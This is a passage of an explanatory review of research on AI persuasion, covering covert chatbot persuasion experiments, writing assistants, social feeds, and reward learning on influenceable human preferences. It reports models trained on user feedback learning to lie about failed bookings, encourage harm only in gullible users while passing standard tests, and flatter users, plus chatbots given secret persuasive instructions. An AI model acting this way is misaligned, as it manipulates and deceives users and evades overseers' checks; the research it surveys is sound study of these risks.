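The people in those experiments had agreed to discuss a political issue. Most people open a chatbot for some other reason, such as planning a trip or fixing a spreadsheet. A company that wants its chatbot to change their minds about a policy has to do so while they work on that other task.

How far this moves opinion depends on two quantities:

average shift = share of users the attempt reaches × average shift among those it reaches

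A company that wants to change opinions about a policy can reach more people by having its chatbot bring the policy up unprompted, but users are then more likely to notice and may argue back or leave. Laboratory experiments have everyone in the treatment group discuss the subject, so they measure how much the discussion changes people's views but not how many users would have that discussion in everyday use.

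### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones, running on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, participants did small tasks with it so that they would come to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

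- 1,422 people used a version with a secret instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people, the control group, used the ordinary version.
- 632 people used the ordinary version and then, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The secret instruction told the model to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, then mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. The model was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening came up.

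Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is connected to many everyday subjects. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, only 60 per cent of the covert group had seen at least one mention, even though the researchers were paying people to have at least ten conversations a week.

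The table also includes an earlier side experiment on the same platform, in which the chatbot covertly defended social media.

| What people received | When measured | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert mentions of basic income for eight weeks | At the end of the eight weeks | 0.034 | −0.000 to 0.069 |
| One overt conversation about basic income | Straight afterwards | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
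| Covert defence of social media, in conversations about social media | While the instruction was active | 0.168 | 0.095 to 0.240 |
| The same | Three weeks later | 0.101 | 0.02 to 0.18 |

The covert effect on views of basic income is about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It is statistically significant only on a preregistered one-sided test, and its confidence interval runs from zero to about twice the estimate. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect. In a hypothetical ballot measure for payments of $1,500 a month, the covert instruction would have moved about 1 per cent of votes in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation would have moved 21 per cent.

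### Why the covert effect was so small

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Among people who completed the final survey, the secret instruction increased by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives the effect on people who had such a conversation because of the instruction, which Velez and colleagues put at 0.068 SD. So if everyone had had such a conversation, the overall effect would have been about twice as large, but still a fifth of what one overt conversation achieved.

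The rest of the gap must come from how little each attempt did. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one. The laboratory work suggests that models persuade by supplying a lot of facts, and an aside has room for only a few. More asides did not help either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

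Timing also makes the comparison somewhat unfair. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas many people in the covert group had last seen basic income mentioned days or weeks before. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, but this is only a hint because they were not randomly selected. In the large British study, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD, or four times the covert effect instead of ten. A second survey four weeks later would have tested this, but the researchers cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

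The social-media experiment shows that covertness alone does not make persuasion weak. In July 2026, before the main study, the researchers gave the chatbots of 4,423 participants one of two secret instructions, which applied only when social media came up. One told the model to argue that social media is good for mental health and never to reveal this aim. The other told it to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, so the model did not have to wait for the topic to come up. The effect was about five times as large as that of the asides about basic income. It was still between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in surveys up to eight weeks after the first survey, but was too small to distinguish from zero by about nine weeks after the instruction ended.

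Selective disclosure probably caused much of the effect. The model had instructions to bring up the benefits of social media, leave out the harms unless the user raised them, and steer web searches towards favourable sources. One of the clearest changes was that people became less likely to think scientists agree that social media is harmful. This is a belief about the evidence, so it would be expected to change in people who had seen only one side of it.

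Together, the two experiments suggest that a slanted chatbot has a real effect when people came to talk about the subject in question, and very little when they didn't. But few conversations are about politics. On the researchers' platform, immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from the AI company Anthropic on American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, during a week in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent of those conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation.

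### What users notice

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about other topics, such as baseball and sinus treatments (Velez et al.). xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. Users noticed almost at once because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. Grok also answers many questions in public, so other people could see and share the replies.

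The episode shows that one edit to an operator's instructions for a chatbot can reach a great many people within hours. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, since a chatbot that answers a question about baseball with a claim about South Africa is more likely to puzzle people than to convince them. It is also weak evidence of how often operators slant their chatbots, because a more careful operator would not have been caught this way.

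The basic-income experiment tested this kind of careful influence, and users still noticed it slightly. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on feeling biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. For comparison, the overt group rated the chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn did.

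Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost because it can drive users away. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, though being paid to use it would hide some loss of interest. They had also consented to a study that might include persuasive material, so they had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary customers.

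The claim that an operator cannot easily strengthen the chatbot's influence has better support. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to mention basic income, generated new replies to them under the overt instruction, and scored both sets with a model that predicts which replies people will prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. An operator who wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or at greater length, and users would probably like the product less and be more likely to work out why.

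### Writing assistants

A writing assistant offers to continue the text whenever the writer pauses, and the writer has to read the suggestion to decide whether to accept it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to reply to a post in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two had an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-3. The researchers used a hidden prompt to instruct the model to explain why social media is good for society for one group, and why it is bad for the other. When a writer argued firmly for the opposite view, the model tended to agree with the writer, so the researchers inserted a second hidden prompt just before the writer's latest sentence to steer the model back to its assigned view.

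Afterwards, participants answered a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant affected both what participants wrote and the views they reported in the survey. The researchers put a gap between the writing task and the main survey question to make participants less likely to guess its purpose and answer accordingly.

Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". The influence comes from which opinions the model makes easiest to write down, rather than from a message somebody composes for an audience, as in ordinary persuasion. A model may favour some opinions by accident, without the user, the operator or the developer knowing.

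The experiment tested what is possible more than what commercial assistants do. The researchers deliberately made the model strongly one-sided, chose a subject few people have entrenched views on, and studied a single session.

A follow-up, *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), examined how the influence happens. The researchers interviewed 19 people right after they wrote with a slanted assistant, while showing them a replay, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then switched from thinking of their own ideas to judging the assistant's, and built on the ones they agreed with. They did not notice the influence and felt fully in control because they could always change the text.

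A topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this may be because the assistant continues what a person has already typed, so it may suggest a topic they were about to reach anyway. The 2023 experiment avoids this problem because the slant each writer got was random. Bhat and colleagues describe the assistant as an agenda-setting technology. Keeping a subject off a city council's agenda leaves people's opinions as they were, but influencing which topics a person thinks about as they write can change the opinion they arrive at.

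People may always be able to edit the text an AI writes for them, but they seldom do. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions, and Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek turned some of what they had provided into a paragraph. When asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, participants changed it only 23 per cent of the time, mostly in minor ways. The paragraphs may already have been accurate, or close enough that participants didn't bother to edit them. These results are not evidence that the participants' own views changed, but other people will judge what the public thinks partly by reading such paragraphs.

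### Feeds

A social media feed has even more opportunities to influence a person than a writing assistant does, because its ranking algorithm determines which posts the person sees and in what order. The algorithm can influence people without writing anything, through selective disclosure of other users' posts.

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election suggested that the feeds' influence on political attitudes was slight. As *Opinion dynamics* (2025) summarises them, one experiment showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, and another showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither reduced polarised opinions.

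Two later experiments on X did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) studied 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser add-on that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved those posts up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of them made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more made them feel about 2 points colder. These effects are much smaller than the 9 or 10 points that a chatbot can achieve in a paid conversation, but people were only using X as they normally would. The method works without the platform's cooperation, but *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that the researchers had no direct access to the feed algorithm, so they could test only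 their own changes to its output.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to either the platform's algorithmically ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions. People who switched the other way did not move back. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

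X's ranked feed favoured conservative posts and political activists over traditional news outlets. People who saw it began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, so the algorithm's influence continued after they had turned it off. This could have happened without anyone at X intending it, because an algorithm that promotes whatever gets a reaction may favour activists.

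This result suggests another interpretation of the Facebook and Instagram experiments. Participants had used a ranked feed for years before the experiments changed part of it. If the feed had already affected whom they followed and what they thought, temporarily removing some of its influence might change nothing. Dahl's comparison, with and without A's act, therefore gives a different answer here depending on which condition comes first, and only people not yet exposed to the influence can provide a clean baseline.

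Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds miss effects that spread between people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other users reshared after seeing them in an algorithmic feed. People in the chronological control group are therefore still partly exposed to the algorithm, so the experiment will usually underestimate the algorithm's effect.

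*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) found that re-ranking social media feeds could also reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. It tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users during the months before the 2024 election. Four were designed to reduce polarisation, for example by showing posts that challenge stereotypes about political opponents, and one was designed to teach people more about the news.

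### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that models out-argue experts, but thinks this has hardly mattered outside experiments. Tadepalli calls what happens in these studies "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have already volunteered their attention, whereas a real canvasser first has to stop someone from closing the door. Participants also probably don't hold the belief very strongly, and they treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source.

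His evidence comes mostly from the 2026 midterm elections and from foreign propaganda. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Only 1.7 per cent of voters replied to one campaign's chatbot texts. OpenAI's first report on propaganda operations that had used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

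The reply rate is the most useful of these figures. If a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1,700 reply. If each of them moved by 12.9 points, as people did in the contest between AI and expert persuaders, the average shift among all 100,000 would be about 0.2 points, and most of that would fade within months. The election result is much less informative. An AI-generated advertisement, like any other, cannot answer a voter's objections, and Republicans may have lost for reasons that would have outweighed any effect of a point or so. The OpenAI report is from 2024, when models were considerably weaker.

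Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a similar argument about attention and adds that people with settled views are harder to persuade. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That would make campaigning a quarter to a half cheaper, a much smaller saving than the price of running a chatbot might suggest, presumably because most of the money is spent on getting people to listen.

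Velez and colleagues argue that even a shift of 1 per cent, their own estimate, can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose 10 million of a country's 100 million voters use a chatbot with a secret instruction, and it moves 1 per cent of them. That is 100,000 votes, or 0.1 per cent of the total, which could decide a very close election. But the true effect in their study might be zero. They also had the chatbot argue against whatever each person already believed, whereas an operator who wanted one side to win would direct some of the persuasion at people who already agreed.

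Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on polarised issues, because people have already heard the arguments. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could have the most influence on matters people hardly think about, such as a local ballot measure or which pension fund to choose. People seldom discuss these with a chatbot, but when they do, they have usually raised the subject themselves and want to know what to think. These conversations are closer to the social-media experiment than to the asides about basic income. Requests for voting advice may be only one conversation in ten thousand, but the people who make them could be unusually easy to influence.

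Chatbots can also start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns whose chatbots text voters first, using instructions and material that the campaign has approved. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, mostly to learn what voters care about but sometimes to change their minds. Texting first gets around the shortage of openings for persuasion in ordinary chatbot use, but a reply rate of 1.7 per cent suggests that it is soon limited by the scarcity of attention that Simon described.

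Covert persuasion can also work well on people who aren't paid study participants. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers in Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView without users' knowledge. The accounts changed more minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's human users, partly by inventing identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. But people post on ChangeMyView because they want others to argue with them, so the AI had as many chances to persuade them as it would in a laboratory. Linch thinks the experiment is in some ways more realistic than ethical ones, since people who want to manipulate others will also lie. He still concludes that AI's persuasive ability in the world at large is probably between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

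The most serious reply is that people may be unable to avoid an AI's influence even if they try. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers future AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. Such a system could influence a person and their friends, allies and social media, until it affected nearly all the information the person saw. This is speculation about systems much more powerful than a chatbot with a secret instruction, and rival systems or careful developers might prevent this kind of influence.

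Feeds already rank people's posts, and email programs already finish their sentences, without anyone having to agree to a political discussion. Tadepalli sets aside influence through recommendations because he is interested in direct argument, and the basic-income experiment tested a chatbot that users could steer away from the subject. Even if their conclusions are right about chatbots, they may not apply to tools that select or write something every time a person uses them. A good way to find out would be to run the writing-assistant experiment for eight weeks in the software people already use for work.

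## AI systems trained on the reactions of people they influence

X's ranked feed suggests that a company can change what people believe and want without anyone there intending it. This can happen whenever a system is scored on how people react and can also change those people, because changing them may raise the score.

### Reward and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Chatbot developers often base the reward on people's judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the usual version, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices,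 and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users.

These methods usually assume that people's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when preferences change.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

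Their model describes a system that acts on a person one step at a time. It has five parts:

- s is the situation outside the person's head.
- θ (theta) is the person's state of mind, meaning anything that affects how they judge the system's actions.
- a is the action the system takes.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the transition, the probability that this action leads to the situation s′ and the state of mind θ′ at the next step.
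- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward that a person in state of mind θ would give for what happened.

θ combines the beliefs (p) and wants (u) that the expected-utility formula keeps apart. Carroll and colleagues combined them because current ways of learning what people want can't reliably separate the two. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline, for instance, may look like someone who wants misleading headlines.

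Since θ can change, the same person may give the same action a different reward on different days, and a developer has to choose which judgement counts. One natural choice is to score each step by the person's state of mind at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

total reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed over the steps t = 0 to H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system tries to maximise its reward. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they count each click as it happens.

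In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if it stops, he goes back to his original views. The original Bob gives an exposure −100, and the converted Bob gives it +100. Suppose the original Bob gives 0 for each step at which the system leaves him alone. The totals are then:

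| Horizon (steps) | Never expose Bob | Expose Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 0 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |

Exposing Bob gives a higher total reward than leaving him alone once the horizon reaches three steps. This would still be true if he gave 10 instead of 0 for each step he was left alone, since exposure would total 0 against 20 over two steps and 100 against 30 over three. The objective therefore has an influence incentive at any horizon of three or more steps, meaning that every best strategy changes Bob. A system that finds the strategy with the highest total will convert him even if nobody gave it that goal.

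Bob would score three exposures at −300 before his conversion and +300 after it. The real-time reward uses his original judgement once and his converted judgement at every later step, so most of the approval the system receives comes from a judgement it changed.

Even if Bob really hated the idea and the first exposure scored −1,000 instead of −100, influencing him would still produce a higher total score from the twelfth step on. Carroll and colleagues add that if the original Bob could keep lowering his score to prevent the conversion, the converted Bob could keep raising his to bring it about, and the adjustments would never end.

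In another of their examples, the system influences a person who would rather be left alone in both their ordinary and altered states of mind. In their ordinary state, they give the system a score of 5 for leaving them alone and 0 for influencing them. In the altered state, they are more generous and give 25 and 20. Over three steps, the system scores 15 by leaving them alone, but 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 by influencing them twice and then leaving them alone. The system gains by making the person score more generously, which is a good reason to doubt that one can simply add up scores a person gives in different states of mind.

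### Judging the whole exchange at the end

A developer could instead ask people to judge the exchange once it is over. Carroll and colleagues call this the final reward. It scores every step by the person's state of mind at the end, so the last θ replaces θₜ in the formula.

This makes influence easier to justify, because the person's original objection no longer counts. Even a single exposure now comes out as worthwhile in Bob's case, because he is a conspiracy theorist by the time he judges it, and he scores it at +100.

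Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback resembles the final reward. A person comparing two answers reads both before choosing, so each answer can affect the standard they use to judge it. An answer can score better if it flatters the reader, sounds authoritative or omits a fact that would count against it. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of changing preferences, since it treats each word of an answer as a small influence on the reader. If each whole answer counts as one step instead, the same training looks more like a system with a horizon of one. Under either interpretation, a person can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed.

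### Short and long horizons

Bob's case suggests keeping the horizon short, since with a horizon of one step the real-time reward gives no reason to expose him. But a short horizon can create other reasons to influence people. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust the site less.

Suppose a trusting reader clicks 10 times a day on ordinary news and 12 times on clickbait. After seeing clickbait, they lose trust and click only 4 times a day on anything. A system that counts only today's clicks chooses clickbait, because 12 is more than 10. Over two days, starting with clickbait gets 12 + 4 = 16 clicks, while showing news on both days gets 20. Showing news and then clickbait gets the highest total, 22, because losing trust on the last day doesn't reduce any clicks being counted. A system that always plans two days ahead keeps showing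 news, because it always has another day to plan for.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The same change could introduce other kinds of influence, such as slowly making people addicted. A longer horizon gives a system time to influence people over many steps and to make up for any reward it gives up at first. It also makes long-term harm count against the system's score, but only if the person's reactions reflect that harm. Planning ahead therefore discourages clickbait, because disillusioned readers click less, but it makes Bob's case worse, because he is delighted once converted.

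Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the arithmetic of Bob's example. It covers cases where a person has two possible states of mind, actions have predictable results, and a person who has changed cannot change back. Suppose that in the long run the system can earn a higher average reward per step from the changed person than from the unchanged one. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every best strategy changes the person. The cost of changing them comes once, but the gain comes at every later step. If the change costs 1,000 and then adds 1 per step, it will have paid for itself soon after the thousandth step. (Strictly, Bob's case falls outside the theorem, because he changes back when the exposure stops.)

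The theorem is about the best possible strategies, which training may not find. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real recommender systems have learned harmful long-term strategies.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose the video it predicted would lead to the most watching over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the data it generates, and the predictions become accurate enough, the system will end up with the same strategy as one that plans the whole session.

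### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds manipulative strategies in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. They then trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whose reactions came from other language models. There were four settings:

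| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it, because it went well at first | Leave out the risks |
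| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The smoking case is the closest to Bob's, because the user starts out undecided and the model gains by changing what they do, though Williams and colleagues concede that this case is unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly learned to tell users what they already wanted to hear, which raises ratings whether or not it changes the users.

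In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried making only some users gullible, while the rest gave harmful encouragement poor ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harm in those users and behave properly with everyone else. Targeting gullible users can raise the average rating. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gullible user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96, but encouraging only the gullible users would raise it by 0.02. The model has to tell the two groups apart, and it could do so even when the users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

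A developer who looked at typical conversations would probably miss this. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 per cent of users.

Two attempted fixes worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about tickets and learned to discourage users in ways that are harder to catch, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

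Targeting also complicates the case for personalised AI. Gârbacea argues that models should learn what each person wants instead of serving an average user who may not exist. She accepts that this risks manipulation, but thinks developers can manage the risk by keeping the same safety limits for everyone. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that such limits will be hard to enforce, because a model can use the same information about a person to serve them better or to learn what they will fall for.

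The main weakness of the experiments is that the users were simulated and the researchers decided what would please them. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, although larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm, so the results provide little evidence about long horizons. They do cite some evidence from real people. In a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and coding questions.

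### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

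Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. Users liked the update in a test against the old version, which persuaded the company to release it. User approval was a poor check for sycophancy because it had helped cause it.

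This is strong evidence that training on approval can make a real product more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that it gives the system an incentive to influence people. A sycophantic chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by working out what someone already thinks and agreeing with it, without changing their views. Researchers have since tested whether this agreement changes people's views anyway.

OpenAI promised to train its models away from sycophancy, but the problem persisted in its models and in other companies' models. In October 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models from several companies endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. When the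 forum had judged the poster wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

### What sycophancy does to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would say they were in the wrong, and read an AI's reply. On a seven-point scale, those whose reply took their side rated themselves about 2 points more in the right than those whose reply did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one ended up about 1 point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so selective disclosure may explain part of the effect.

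The first experiment compared flattery with replies that agreed with the people who thought the user was wrong, so the difference between the groups could come from flattery, criticism or both. A decision-making experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) helps separate these effects because it compared both a sycophantic chatbot and an ordinary one with a control group. Among people who leaned one way at the start, the sycophantic chatbot strengthened that leaning, and the ordinary one weakened it by about the same amount. Among people who leaned the other way, the sycophantic chatbot also seemed to strengthen their leaning, but the evidence was weaker, and the ordinary chatbot had almost no effect.

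Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied effects over a longer period in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The neutral one gave several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. Compared with its users, people with the sycophantic chatbot became relatively more inclined to seek advice from it rather than from friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people.

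This may be a change in wants, since people came to prefer a different source of advice. But much of the effect was associated with feeling understood by the chatbot, which is partly a belief about it. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people more certain of their views or less humble about what they knew than the neutral one did. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one conversation with it did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more. A flattering chatbot may have less effect on people's opinions than Cheng and colleagues' larger figures suggest, at least when compared with a neutral chatbot rather than a critical one.

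Users' liking for sycophancy is better established. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, when a third would be expected to by chance. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), people discussed their opinions with different versions of a chatbot. The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic in the researchers' tests, and people rated it higher than an objective version by 0.78 points out of 5 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

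Cheng and colleagues worry that this could become a cycle in which people rate sycophantic models more highly, developers train on the ratings, and users come to rely on the models more. There is now good evidence that people reward sycophancy and that training on their ratings can increase it. Research still needs to show that a model gets better ratings by making people easier to please, as the system does with Bob. In these experiments, the researchers measured people's reactions to models they had made sycophantic, but did not train the models further on the reactions of people the models had already changed.

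### Signs in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments can't show how often conversations outside the laboratory go wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Several of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which develops Claude. They used an automated tool to rate the conversations without exposing users' private data, and looked for three ways a conversation might distort someone's thinking or behaviour.

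They illustrate these with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

- *Reality distortion* would leave the person with a false belief, such as that the forest is only scrubland.
- *Value judgment distortion* would lead them to a judgement that doesn't reflect their own values, such as putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest.
- *Action distortion* would have them act against their values, for example by sending an AI-written public comment that doesn't express their view.

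The false description of the forest changes a belief (p), and the borrowed judgement changes a want (u), at least for the moment. The public comment changes neither, but the person has delegated acting on their beliefs and wants.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though even that rate can affect many people. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. The worst examples included a chatbot confirming elaborate stories of persecution and one writing romantic messages for a user over more than 50 exchanges, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending each one.

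The researchers call the distortion they measured "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person really valued or what they did afterwards. The rates include any conversation that could have distorted someone's beliefs, values or actions, and nobody knows how many did. If a chatbot calls a user's partner "toxic", for example, the user may ignore it, may already have thought so, or may leave the partner and be glad of it. A few users did report harm. Some acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had supported, and others regretted sending messages it had drafted. One said "it wasn't me".

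Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The data included only conversations that users chose to rate, and those users may not be typical. They may also have had good reasons to be pleased, since someone can sensibly ask for help with a difficult message. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a change in the models, in the users, or in which conversations users chose to rate.

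Because users rated these conversations higher, a model rewarded for every thumbs-up would learn to repeat them. Replacing users' ratings with a more carefully trained reward model is not enough to prevent this. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that its developers had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to distort.

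## Detecting and measuring influence

A transcript of a conversation with Claude doesn't show what the user would have thought without it, and any measure of influence needs an estimate of this. In the model they used for Bob's case, Carroll and colleagues say that a system's strategy π influences the person if

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀)

Here ξ is the path of the person's state of mind over time (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on), and π₀ is inaction, the strategy of doing nothing at every step. The system influences the person if the probabilities of the possible paths differ from those under inaction.

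Comparing a person's beliefs before and after can miss influence or suggest it where there was none. Suppose a man would have lost interest in conspiracy theories within a year, but his feed keeps showing them to him and he goes on believing them. The feed has influenced him even though his beliefs haven't changed. Conversely, someone who changes their mind about a war while using a chatbot may have done so because they followed the news.

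An average can also hide influence. If a feed moves half its users from 50 to 70 on some scale and the other half from 50 to 30, the average stays at 50, although the feed has moved everyone.

### What counts as inaction

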